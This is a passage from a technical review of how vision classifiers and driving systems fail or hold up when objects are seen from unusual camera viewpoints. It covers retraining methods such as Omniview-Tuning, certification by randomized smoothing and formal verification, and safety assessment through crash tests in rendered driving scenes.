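
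Convolutional networks improved less, by 14 to 24 points. ResNet-50 reached only 31.28%, compared with 59.61% on objects it had never seen. A longer list of possible labels might explain the gap, but until someone confirms the cause, the results on the 100 test objects are the better measure of VIAT.

### Omniview-Tuning and its four million pictures

VIAT would take a lot of compute for large vision-language models, and retraining all their weights on a few categories could make them less accurate on everything else. *Omniview-Tuning* avoids VIAT's viewpoint search by using a large stock of existing views, and trains only a small number of added weights.

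The training data is MVCap, a dataset of 4.6 million image-caption pairs. The paper reports more than 100,000 objects in its text but 94,600 in one of its tables. About 24,500 are 3D models, each rendered from 100 random viewpoints in the upper hemisphere. The rest are real objects from the video collection MVImgNet, with about 30 frames each. Another AI model, InstructBLIP, wrote the captions. It described some views of a couch as a bed or a chair, so the team included the correct category in its prompt.

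Training combines two goals. The usual one for such models is to make a picture's features similar to those of its own caption and different from those of other captions. The added goal is to give different views of one object similar features. Leaving out a margin term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in O_i} d(z_{ij},\, c_i)$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the list of features for view $j$ of object $i$, $c_i$ is the centre of that object's features, $d$ is the cosine distance, and $O_i$ contains the five views farthest from the centre. With 100 views per object, comparing every pair would take 4,950 distances, and pulling all the views together could distort features that were already good.

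The centre is a weighted average of the views. Each view's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its distances to its five nearest neighbours, so unusual views affect the centre much less than typical ones. If all five distances are 0.02, the weight is 10, and if they are all 0.1, it is 2.

The text encoder stays fixed. In the image encoder, the team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices, $BA$. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, the two thin matrices at rank 8 contain 12,288 numbers, compared with 589,824 in the original. A small extra module, VIFormer, then adjusts the image encoder's output features, and the model combines the adjusted features, weighted 10%, with the unadjusted ones, weighted 90%. For OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, training changes 6.6 million of 151 million parameters.

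One pass through MVCap and ImageNet takes about 12 GPU-hours for models of that size. The published number of training steps amounts to roughly three passes, or about 40 GPU-hours, which is a tenth of the time VIAT takes on a smaller network.

### What the tuning gains and costs

The table shows accuracy before and after tuning. MetaCLIP is a version of CLIP trained on more carefully selected data. OOD-CV contains photographs of objects in unusual poses, and CIFAR-100 contains tiny photographs in 100 categories.

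| Test | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+ (renders) | 37.1% → 59.5% | 53.2% → 69.8% | 66.4% → 75.4% |
| ImageNet-V (renders) | 54.4% → 61.9% | 65.7% → 72.2% | 77.3% → 79.3% |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses | 46.9% → 52.8% | 52.4% → 57.3% | 58.9% → 57.0% |
| MIRO | 33.0% → 35.4% | 42.3% → 50.0% | 48.1% → 46.4% |
| ImageNet | 66.5% → 67.8% | 75.2% → 77.3% | 79.1% → 77.7% |
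| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% → 65.0% | 83.7% → 79.2% | 84.1% → 84.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.0% → 50.3% | 74.5% → 71.3% | 81.8% → 77.0% |

The gains are again largest on ImageNet-V+, but the comparison again favors the tuned models because MVCap includes objects from IM3D. The photographs in OOD-CV and MIRO are a fairer test. Both OpenCLIP models improved on them by 2 to 8 points, a better result than VIAT achieved on most of its photographic tests, and MVCap's real video frames may be the reason. But MetaCLIP ViT-L/14, the strongest model before tuning, became slightly worse on both, so the method may do little for models that already handle unusual angles fairly well.

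*Omniview-Tuning* reports only a small loss on other pictures, averaging 2.6 points for OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 over five sets of altered or unusual images. The loss on one of those sets, ImageNet-R, was 10.7 points, but a gain of 8.0 points on another partly offset it in the average. The same model lost 10.8 points on CIFAR-100. Its ImageNet score rose, but the tuning included ImageNet's training photographs, so that score can't be used to judge whether the model kept its general abilities. The larger OpenCLIP model lost less.

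The team also put a tuned CLIP into LLaVA and had the resulting model describe pictures. The 13-billion-parameter version named the object correctly in 26.4% of ImageNet-V+ pictures, up from 21.2%. On photographs of unusual poses, the share fell from 48.6% to 48.2%, so tuning again did not help on real pictures.

Most of the improvement came from aligning views. For OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, training on the captions alone raised the average over the four viewpoint tests from 53.4% to 56.0%. Adding VIFormer raised it to 57.5%, and adding the alignment raised it to 62.3%. Choosing outlying views rather than random ones mattered much less. For OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, the average was 52.6% when the team aligned the outlying views of each object, and 51.5% or 51.9%, depending on the version, when it aligned randomly chosen views.

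### Choosing which views to add

Even if random views do nearly as well as outliers, a more careful choice of views might do better. In *Splat2Real*, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this for depth estimation, where a network predicts the distance to each point in a picture. They built Gaussian-splatting copies of 20 indoor scenes, added up to 2,000 rendered views per scene to the training data, and tested the networks on real video frames.

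One strategy chose random views close to the original camera positions. Another, called coverage, repeatedly picked the view that revealed the most new surface. A third also penalized views far from the original cameras, with the score

$$\text{score}(v) = (\text{new surface seen from } v) \times e^{-d(v)/0.35}$$

where $d(v)$ is the distance to the nearest original camera in metres, with a small addition for turning. A view that reveals 200 new patches from 0.7 metres away scores 27, so it loses to one that reveals only 60 patches from 0.1 metres away, which scores 45.

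The table gives the average error as a share of the true distance. The last column averages the results for 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 added views.

| Strategy | No added views | 200 or more added views |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.36 | 0.367 |
| Coverage | 0.34 | 0.397 |
| Coverage with distance penalty | 0.35 | 0.374 |
| Coverage with distance penalty and quality guard | 0.31 | 0.317 |

Choosing views by coverage did not beat choosing them at random, with or without the distance penalty. Only the guarded version did better than random choice. When the splatting copy of a scene is poor, this version often uses renders of an ordinary 3D surface model instead. But it was already ahead by about the same amount with no added views, so its advantage seems to come from better pictures rather than better viewpoints. Combining random choice with the same guard would have been the natural way to check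 this.

Adding views didn't help much under any strategy, possibly because the copies were crude. Lim and Choi skipped the usual optimisation of the Gaussians to save time, and the renders averaged only 10.9 dB against real frames, far below the 24 to 43 dB of ViewFool's copies. Training also lasted only 400 steps. The results may not apply to good copies or to naming objects, but they give no reason to prefer coverage over random choice.

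Mixing renders with photographs has better support. Niżeniec and Iwanowski (2025), in *Computer vision training dataset generation for robotic environments using Gaussian splatting*, trained object detectors on photographs, on splatting renders, or on many renders plus a few photographs. Detectors trained on the mixture did best on new photographs. *InfiNoVA* likewise puts original and rendered views into every batch when it trains robots.

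Another option may be to correct the picture instead of the network. *AnyCamVLA* re-renders a robot's camera picture as if the camera were still where it was during training. In simulation, this worked better than fine-tuning the robot's control model on extra rendered viewpoints. It could suit a warehouse camera knocked slightly out of place, but the re-rendered picture may be wrong where it shows a side of the object that the camera doesn't see.

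### Checking a retrained classifier

The test set should contain objects that the network never saw in training, because new views of a familiar object mostly test memory. For the same reason, a network trained on IM3D needs a test other than ImageNet-V+. If the only purpose is to recognise one particular forklift, memorising it is fine, and the test should use new photographs of it taken on another day.

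After retraining, the tester should search again from the beginning, since fixing the old failures may have shifted them to other viewpoints. The new search should use a different method from the one that supplied the training views. ViewFool is a weak check on a network trained with GMVFool, because the two use nearly the same updates and the same bounds. A few thousand random views and a CMA-Search started from correctly classified views would be a more independent check. Rendering the test objects with Gaussian splatting instead of Instant-NGP would also help, because a gain that depends on one renderer's defects should shrink under another.

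The decisive test is to have the network label photographs from ordinary and difficult angles before and after retraining. Suppose each photograph shows a different object, and retraining corrects 20 errors but introduces 8 new ones. If retraining had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so this would be reasonable evidence of improvement. The tester should also include unrelated pictures, such as drawings or photographs of other kinds of objects, to detect drops in accuracy like OpenCLIP's on ImageNet-R.

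Anyone who builds copies of real objects already has about 100 photographs of each, taken from many sides. Adding these photographs to the training set takes almost no extra work and can't teach the classifier what renders look like, so it makes sense to try this before more elaborate methods.

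## Certifying that no failure lies within a range of views

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a classifier doesn't fail at any viewpoint in a stated range, including viewpoints nobody rendered. A search can't provide this guarantee, even after retraining, because it can miss failures. Randomised smoothing needs little compute, but its guarantee covers a modified version of the classifier. Formal verification certifies the classifier itself, but so far only for small camera movements or very simple pictures.

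### Turning the classifier into a vote

Randomised smoothing replaces a single answer with a vote. To label an object from viewpoint $v$, the program draws many random viewpoints around $v$, renders the object from each, and classifies every render. The most common label is the answer:

$$g(v) = \arg\max_{c}\ P\big[f(R(v+\varepsilon)) = c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

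A guarantee is possible because the vote changes slowly as the centre moves. The viewpoints sampled around two neighbouring centres come from largely overlapping distributions, so the two votes can't differ much.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee of this kind for noise added to pixels. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) extended the idea to parameters such as rotation angle. It had to account for rounding, because rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then by 5 does not give exactly the same pixels as rotating it by 15. ViewRS, Ruan and colleagues' method for certifying viewpoints, avoids this problem by rendering each picture directly from the digital copy.

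### How far the centre can move

Suppose the right label wins a share $p$ of the votes at $v$, and the centre of the cloud then moves a distance $r$. The share falls most if the right answers lie where the new cloud is thinnest relative to the old one. Both clouds are bell curves of equal width, so the ratio of new density to old rises steadily in the direction of movement. In the worst case, therefore, a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction separates the right answers behind it from the wrong ones ahead.

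The right answers fill a share $p$ of the old cloud, so the boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ ahead of the old centre. Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. After the move, the share of right answers is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big)$$

This stays above one half, and the right label keeps its majority, as long as

$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

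The right-hand side is the certified radius. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.933$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.5 and the radius is 0.15.

| Distance moved | Lowest possible share of right votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% |
| 0.05 | 84.1% |
| 0.10 | 69.1% |
| 0.15 | 50.0% |

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample of votes and uses a cautious lower bound.

### Translating a radius into degrees

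ViewRS measures each viewpoint parameter in units of half its permitted range. With ViewFool's bounds, a radius of 0.1 allows 18 degrees of yaw, 3 of pitch or 7 of roll. Ruan and colleagues print the yaw and pitch figures the other way round, but their bounds are ±180 degrees for yaw and ±30 for pitch, so the 18 must belong to yaw.

Each of these figures applies only if the other five numbers stay fixed. The radius limits the combined distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all six numbers change by equal fractions of their ranges, a radius of 0.1 allows only 7.3 degrees of yaw, 1.2 of pitch and 2.9 of roll, together with small shifts.

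### Results for eight networks

Ruan and colleagues certified eight networks on the IM3D test objects, before and after retraining with VIAT. They used 1,000 renders per object, a failure probability of 0.001 and $\sigma = 0.1$. The starting view was the same for every object, with a roll of 65 degrees and the other five numbers at zero. Certified accuracy here seems to mean the share of objects for which the vote gives the right label with a certificate.

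| Network | Mean radius, before → after | Certified accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.105 → 0.150 | 41% → 77% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.081 → 0.129 | 24% → 66% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.167 → 0.201 | 78% → 94% |
| Swin-B | 0.184 → 0.193 | 85% → 90% |

After retraining, ResNet-50's mean radius grew from about 19 to 27 degrees when only yaw varied. Its low certified accuracy before retraining is surprising, because the starting view is ordinary for most objects and the network classified 85.6% of photographs correctly. Unfamiliarity with renders may explain part of this gap, and therefore part of the improvement after retraining. With 100 test objects, Swin-B's rise from 85% to 90% could easily be chance.

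The settings also limit how large a radius can be. Even if all 1,000 votes are right, the true share could be slightly below 100%. The lower bound is the share at which 1,000 right votes in a row would occur with probability 0.001:

$$p = 0.001^{1/1000} = 0.9931, \qquad \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) = 0.1 \times 2.46 = 0.246$$

No network can score above 0.246 on this test, so it understates the differences among the best ones. A network that is right on 99.9% of nearby views has a true radius of 0.31, and one that is right on 99.9999% has a true radius of 0.48, but both would score at or just below 0.246. With 100,000 renders the maximum score rises to 0.38, but rendering them at 60 per second takes 28 minutes per starting view.

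The cap also means that the mean radius can't count uncertified objects as zero. If it did, ResNet-50's 41 certified objects would have needed a mean radius of 0.256 before retraining, which is above the cap. The mean may cover only certified objects. The mean after retraining would then include many objects that were too hard to certify before, so it would understate the improvement. Or the noise may have been wider than assumed, since the paper describes 0.1 as the variance but uses it as the standard deviation in its formula.

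### What the certificate covers

A ViewRS certificate applies to the result of the vote, not to the classifier's individual predictions. Suppose only the yaw varies, so that $\sigma = 0.1$ means 18 degrees, and the classifier fails in a band 3 degrees wide centred on the starting view. About 93.3% of the votes are still right, so the certified radius is 27 degrees, even though the classifier fails at the starting view itself. The certificate does rule out any failing region large enough to make the vote wrong at a view within the radius.

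For the guarantee to apply in use, the deployed system would have to take the vote itself, over randomly drawn nearby views. A warehouse camera takes one picture from one position, and the system can't render the forklift from nearby positions unless it has already identified the object. Voting over several frames from a moving camera comes closer, but the frames are not independent random draws.

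The certificate also covers only renders of one reconstructed object, so flaws in the reconstruction can make it wrong about the real object. The permitted chance of a false certificate is 0.1% per object, so the chance that at least one of 100 is false is at most 10%.

Finally, the certified region, a six-dimensional ball of radius 0.15, fills less than a millionth of ViewFool's full range. Covering the full range would take more than a million starting views per object, with 1,000 renders for each view.

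### Smoothing over camera motion

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) had already applied smoothing to a moving camera in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*. They simulated a room of 3 by 3 metres with one of 20 objects on a table, and stored it as a dense cloud of coloured points. Their certificate allows a different amount of noise on each axis. For a turn $\theta$ about a fixed axis and shifts $t_x$, $t_y$ and $t_z$, the label holds if

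$$\sqrt{\Big(\frac{\theta}{\sigma_\theta}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{t_x}{\sigma_x}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{t_y}{\sigma_y}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{t_z}{\sigma_z}\Big)^2} < \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

They tested one axis at a time, with 1,000 samples and 99% confidence. They certified 81.7% of the test pictures for movements of up to 10 centimetres towards or away from the object, using a ResNet-50 trained on such movements, and 88.3% for turns of up to 7 degrees about the line of sight.

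The same experiment shows that the guarantee doesn't apply to the original classifier. When the team tried 100 camera positions within the same 10 centimetres, the ResNet-50 without the vote was right at all of them for only 77.5% of the pictures, below the 81.7% certified for the vote.

These certificates also cover much less change of viewpoint than ViewRS does. The camera rotates in place, which moves the object within the picture but reveals no new side of it. Only the sideways and vertical shifts reveal anything new, and the team certified these up to 5 centimetres at a distance of 2.8 metres, which changes the direction of view by about 1 degree.

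Hu and colleagues used a real robot arm to take the vote over ten nearby camera positions, leaving out the certificate. Accuracy under the worst of ten small movements improved on every axis, but by at most 3.5 percentage points. Moving the arm ten times for each label would be slow in practice.

A second method needs only one picture once the classifier is in use. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the camera's path into thousands of small steps and renders each in advance. The classifier then labels many copies of a picture, each with random noise added to its pixels, and takes the most common label. This vote guarantees that the label stays the same under pixel changes up to a certain size. If the guarantee around each render is large enough to cover the difference from the next, it covers the whole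 path.

For movements of up to 1 centimetre in depth, this took 3,500 renders instead of 10,000 and certified 39.2% of the pictures, compared with 49.1% for the earlier method. Both figures are far below the 81.7% from 2022, probably because the team had trained these classifiers to tolerate pixel noise instead of camera movement. Needing no extra camera positions during use is a bigger advantage than saving 6,500 renders, which matters little with a fast renderer. The guarantee still depends on a point cloud, and the team did not test it on real scenes.

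### Verifying the classifier itself

Formal verification uses no vote and has no chance of error. It calculates the lowest and highest values each pixel can take over a range of camera positions, then tracks these bounds through the network layer by layer. If the correct label's score stays above all the others, the range contains no failure. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* introduced this approach for camera movement because statistical certificates are occasionally false.

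This kind of verification is difficult to scale. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a test based on the same simulated room, with networks of four and six layers, pictures of 32 × 56 pixels, and camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The smoothing certificates of 2022 covered movements 10,000 times as large.

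Flat objects such as road signs are easier, because their pictures change in a way that a formula describes exactly. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) use this in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. When a camera with focal length $f$ turns sideways by an angle $\kappa$, the pixel at horizontal distance $x$ from the picture's centre shows what was previously at

$$x_0 = f \tan\big(\kappa + \arctan(x/f)\big)$$

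The formula doesn't include depth, so the method doesn't need a 3D copy. As $\kappa$ varies, the pixel's brightness follows a curve. The program fits straight lines above and below the curve, then uses the curve's steepest possible slope to ensure it never crosses them. Suppose the brightness is 0.40 at 0 degrees and 0.50 at 1 degree, and it can't change by more than 0.3 per degree. Between those angles, it can't exceed $(0.40 + 0.50 + 0.3)/2 = 0.60$.

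Durand and colleagues verified 76% of handwritten-digit pictures for turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for 5 degrees and none for 10. They verified no traffic-sign pictures for turns of up to 5 degrees or shifts of up to 1 metre, although 178 of those runs timed out. For a network that detects whether a runway is visible, they verified 16% of pictures for shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of 1 degree. An unverified picture isn't necessarily a failure, because the pixel bounds also include pictures that no camera could take.

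### Bounds through a splatting renderer

For solid objects, the bounds have to pass through a renderer. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this for Gaussian splatting. The depth order of the ellipsoids that make up the scene can change as the camera moves, and bounds that allow for every order become very loose. The method therefore compares the ellipsoids in pairs and reduces each one's contribution according to which others lie in front of it. This produces the same image as sorting them by depth, but with tighter bounds.

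One test scene was a toy bulldozer made of 56,989 ellipsoids, rendered at 80 × 80 pixels. The team split turns of up to 0.3 radians (17 degrees) about one axis into 60 parts, and the calculation took 138 minutes. The calculated lowest and highest colours of a pixel were 0.64 apart on average, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. Random sampling found an average spread of 0.47, so the bounds were not much wider than necessary. In a real garden scene, the bounds were almost 14 times as wide as the sampled spread.

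Li and colleagues compute bounds on the images but do not verify a classifier. An average distance of 0.64 means that each colour value can vary by roughly 0.18 either way, more than ten times the 4/255 used in perturbation tests. A verifier would have to split the range of views much more finely or take into account that all the pixels depend on the same camera movement. Long, thin ellipsoids loosen the bounds most, so a tester planning to use this method should penalise them when building the copy. The team leaves neural radiance fields to future work.

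Two papers certify tasks other than object classification. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) estimates the camera's position from pictures of known targets, with guarantees over all six viewpoint numbers. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends certification from labels to a robot's actions.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Range of movement | Share certified | Main cost |
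|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViewRS (Ruan and colleagues) | vote over nearby renders, 0.1% chance of error | 27° around the object on average | 77% of objects (ResNet-50, retrained) | 1,000 renders |
| Camera motion smoothing (Hu and colleagues) | vote over nearby views, 1% chance of error | 10 cm in depth | 81.7% of pictures | 1,000 views and a point cloud |
| Pixel-wise smoothing (Hu and colleagues) | vote over noisy copies of one picture, small chance of error | 1 cm in depth | 39.2% of pictures | 3,500 renders and a point cloud |
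| Flat-scene verification (Durand and colleagues) | the classifier itself | 1° turn | 76% of digits, 1% of runway pictures | seconds to hours |
| Splatting bounds (Li and colleagues) | pixel colours only | 17° turn | no classifier tested | 138 minutes |

Only smoothing is currently practical for a solid object seen from widely different sides, and it is much more useful when the camera's range is narrow. The warehouse camera sees the forklift from every yaw angle but only between 56 and 82 degrees of roll. At a fixed distance and without tilt, 18 overlapping circles of radius 0.15 cover that band. If the certified radius at each of the 18 centres is at least 0.15, the vote is right over the whole band, with at most a 1.8% chance that any certificate is false. The 18,000 renders take five minutes at 60 per second. The tester should repeat this at several distances and keep every render that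 the classifier got wrong, because those renders show where small failing regions remain inside the certified band.

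## What viewpoint tests contribute to a safety assessment

Viewpoint tests can list views that a classifier mislabels, or certify that a range of views contains none. Whether a wrong label endangers anyone depends on how often the camera sees those views in use and on what the rest of the system does with the label.

### Existence, size and exposure

A search such as ViewFool can show that a failure exists, and photographs of the real object can confirm it. The tester can then use random views or a grid to measure the size of the failing region, as a share of the permitted range of viewpoints. Exposure is the share of frames or encounters in which the system views an object from within that region. Rendering cannot measure exposure, because it depends on where vehicles drive and where the camera is mounted.

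The size of a failure region, measured as a share of the viewpoint range, can differ widely from how often the classifier encounters it in use. A region that fills a tenth of the range may never occur because shelving blocks the approach from that side, while one that fills only 0.1% may include the angle at which every forklift leaves the loading bay.

If region $k$ accounts for a share $q_k$ of all frames and the classifier is wrong on a share $e_k$ of them, the failing regions together contribute

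$$\text{frame error} = \sum_k q_k\, e_k$$

In an invented example, a camera at a junction of two warehouse aisles stops an automatic cart whenever the classifier recognises an approaching forklift. One region of viewpoints where the classifier often fails accounts for 2% of frames, and the classifier is wrong on 90% of those. This region adds 1.8 percentage points (0.02 × 0.90) to the frame error rate, which looks tolerable.

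Suppose that each approach lasts 5 seconds and the camera takes 10 frames per second. A thousand approaches then produce 50,000 frames, of which 1,000 are in the failing region, and the classifier gets 900 of those wrong. The danger depends on how these errors are distributed.

| | Every forklift crosses the region briefly | A few forklifts stay in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in the region | 1 in each of 1,000 approaches | all 50 in each of 20 approaches |
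| Wrong frames | 900 | 900 |
| Added frame error | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Approaches without one right frame | 0 | up to 18 |

The average over frames is the same in both cases, but the cart stops every time in the first and may fail to stop for 18 forklifts in the second.

The second case is more likely when a collision is coming. If two vehicles on a collision course keep their speed and direction, a camera on one views the other from a constant angle as they approach. A vehicle that will pass 5 metres to one side of the camera appears to rotate. The camera views it from 9 degrees off the vehicle's nose when it is 30 metres ahead and from 45 degrees off when it is 5 metres ahead. Vehicles that will miss therefore tend to leave a narrow region of failing viewpoints, while vehicles that will hit tend to stay in it. A camera mounted high up still views an approaching vehicle from a steepening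 angle, which helps a little. The assessor should therefore count encounters as well as frames.

### More frames, tracking and other sensors

Frames from nearly the same viewpoint tend to share their errors, as in Dong and colleagues' videos of real objects, so 50 frames are not 50 independent chances to get the label right. If the errors were independent, all 50 frames would be wrong with probability $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%, and the 20 bad approaches would contain about 0.1 complete misses instead of 18.

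Tracking software, which follows an object from frame to frame, has the same limitation. Suppose it accepts a forklift once the classifier has recognised it in three of the last five frames. A single wrong frame then does no harm. A forklift that enters the failing region after being accepted may also be safe, as long as the tracker keeps following it when the classifier no longer recognises it. But a forklift that first appears inside the region will not be tracked while it stays there. The assessor should therefore test sequences that begin in the failing region.

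A second sensor helps if it fails at different times from the first. Two cameras 20 centimetres apart view a forklift at 10 metres from directions that differ by only 1.1 degrees, so both will usually fall within a failing region tens of degrees wide. A camera on the opposite wall sees another side of the forklift. Radar and laser scanners don't depend on the object's appearance in the same way, and a cart that stops for any solid obstacle doesn't need to classify it correctly. A classification error matters when it changes what the cart does, so mistaking a forklift for a lorry may be harmless, but mistaking it for shelving isn't.

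With 40 approaches a day, a 1.8% chance of a complete miss gives 0.72 misses a day. If a radar misses 5% of forklifts, independently of the camera, both sensors fail about once every 28 days. If the radar misses 30% of the forklifts that the camera misses, perhaps because a rack hides part of them from both, both fail about once every five days. The assessor needs the radar's miss rate for the forklifts that the camera misses, because multiplying the two sensors' average error rates doesn't account for shared causes of failure.

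Exposure, the share of approaches that enter the failing region, is an estimate. If none of 300 logged approaches enters that region, this suggests that the true share is below 1%, just as 300 correct random views would suggest a failure rate below 1%. The log's 15,000 frames don't make the estimate more precise.

### Driving a whole system through rendered scenes

A test of the complete system can replace much of this arithmetic. In an open-loop test, a driving program receives recorded pictures, and the tester compares its planned path with the path the human driver took. The plan never affects the next picture. In a closed-loop test, the program drives, and the simulator must render what the cameras would record from each new position. Neural rendering made closed-loop tests possible in scenes learned from real recordings. UniSim was an early system of this kind, and NeuRAD, a radiance-field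 renderer for driving scenes, improved on it.

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) built crash tests on NeuRAD. They started from 14 recordings of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. In each scene they removed the moving vehicles, then put one back so that a crash would follow in about 4 seconds unless the car reacted. The inserted vehicle stood still in the lane, came head-on or crossed from the side. They ran every scenario 100 times with small random changes to this vehicle's position, angle and speed.

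Each run repeats four steps. NeuRAD renders the views from the cameras around the car, the driving program plans a path, a controller converts the path into steering and acceleration, and a simple model of the car calculates its next position. The score imitates the five stars of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{without a collision} \\ 4 \max(0,\ 1 - v_i/v_r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

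Here $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ is what it would have been without any reaction. A car that brakes from 10 metres per second to 4 before impact gets 2.4 points.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, two networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path, with and without an extra step that moves the path away from predicted obstacles. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that uses the networks' detections and brakes for anything less than two seconds ahead in the car's path.

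| Driving program | Score | Collisions, standing vehicle | Collisions, head-on | Collisions, from the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network only | 0.73 | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| VAD, network only | 0.66 | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| UniAD with the extra step | 1.84 | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD with the extra step | 2.75 | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 2.65 | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
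| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 2.67 | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

The braking rule avoided more than 90% of the standing vehicles using the same detections with which the networks alone mostly crashed. So the networks had generally detected the vehicle but planned a path into it. A viewpoint test of the detector would have found little wrong in those scenes. A good planner can also fail because the detector misses a vehicle, so an assessor needs to test recognition and driving together to find out which errors matter.

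The percentages look more precise than they are, because the 100 runs of a scenario are close variations of one another, and all the runs come from 14 recordings. The inserted vehicle follows a fixed path and never reacts to the car. The scenarios include no rain. They also include no pedestrians, because the renderer can't handle bodies that change shape.

Driving programs have improved a great deal since. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several in AlpaSim, a newer simulator built on reconstructed scenes. A program scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres or more from its route. UniAD scored zero in 349 of 433 scenes, while their own program, Lao Siji, scored zero in 35 on average. The comparison favours Lao Siji because they trained it on other AlpaSim scenes, and these 433 helped them make design choices. However, it also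 came third in a competition with a hidden test.

The causes of the zeros matter as much as their number. For UniAD, 236 came from leaving the road or the route and only 65 from hitting something in front. The driver-assistance program openpilot, already used on real roads, scored zero in 247 scenes before any retraining. It keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but can't turn at junctions, so many of those failures probably involve a task it wasn't designed to do. The total alone is therefore a poor guide to the risk on a motorway.

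### Do results on renders carry over to real driving?

Ljungbergh and colleagues checked this by giving both networks the original recordings and then rendered versions of them. UniAD's average path error over three seconds grew from 1.16 to 1.24 metres, and its detection score fell from 0.490 to 0.489. VAD changed more, with its path error growing from 1.01 to 1.16 metres and its detection score falling from 0.449 to 0.413. In the edited scenes, UniAD detected the inserted vehicle 83% to 98% of the time at distances of 5 to 25 metres, although a detection counted if it was within 2 metres of the vehicle's true position.

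Lindström and colleagues found a much larger gap with the same renderer and collection of recordings. They tested three detectors, before the retraining described earlier, on real pictures and on renders from identical camera positions. Average precision, a standard detection score, fell by 58% for FCOS3D (from 32.2 to 13.5), 48% for PETR (from 38.6 to 20.2) and 24% for BEVFormer (from 38.4 to 29.1).

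The two results can both be right because the tests differed. Ljungbergh and colleagues used a larger version of NeuRAD on 14 chosen recordings, ignored pedestrians and counted only objects within VAD's range of 30 metres. Lindström and colleagues used 111 scenes and objects up to 50 metres away, and found that detections on renders and photographs agreed less as distance grew. Because a renderer's reality gap varies with such conditions, an assessor has to measure it with the detector under test, on the kinds of objects and at the distances that matter.

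Render quality also has to be measured away from the recorded path, which is harder because there are no photographs there. When Lindström and colleagues moved the rendered camera 2 metres sideways, the agreement between BEVFormer's detections on renders and on real pictures fell from 77.4% to 59.5%. Bad renders explain only part of such drops. A program that maps lanes and road edges scored 5.2 when the cameras turned by 90 degrees and 17.3 after training on rotated renders, so the unfamiliar angle was probably much of the problem. *MV2* (Jawahar and Laskar, 2026) offers a more direct way to measure the rendering itself. Its data come from several vehicles, so a tester can build a scene from one vehicle's cameras and compare the renders with another's photographs. Render quality declined as the two viewpoints moved farther apart.

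Few studies compare complete drives. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) does so on a 450-metre residential street in Munich. A steering network drove a real car along the street three times without failing. In a copy of the street rendered with ordinary computer graphics, the same network failed all three times, after 20% to 23% of the route. With images from a Gaussian-splatting copy, the network completed all three drives.

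The ordinary simulator produced a false alarm, which the more realistic splatting renders eliminated. The splatting version still matched the real drive only loosely, with the car outside its driving corridor for 67% of the drive, by about half a metre on average. Because the real car never failed, the experiment can't show whether the renders would have revealed a real failure, which matters more for safety.

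In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call that second danger false confidence. They reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real tests. Although 94% report some measurement or validation, only 61 studies use more than one type of measure, such as picture quality, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Most of the studies therefore can't link differences in the pictures to differences in the test results.

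A steering network could give the right angle both on the road and in a simulator, but rely on lane markings in one and on the sky in the other. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) tests for such differences using real pictures and their synthetic counterparts. The method looks for a small change to each picture that shifts the system's output by a set amount, maps where the change falls, and measures how far the two maps differ. Across ten image generators and three driving networks, pairs with similar pictures or similar outputs did not reliably have similar maps. The generators were diffusion models rather than reconstructions, and the maps depend on the search settings, so I would treat this as a reason to investigate a simulator, not as grounds for rejecting one.

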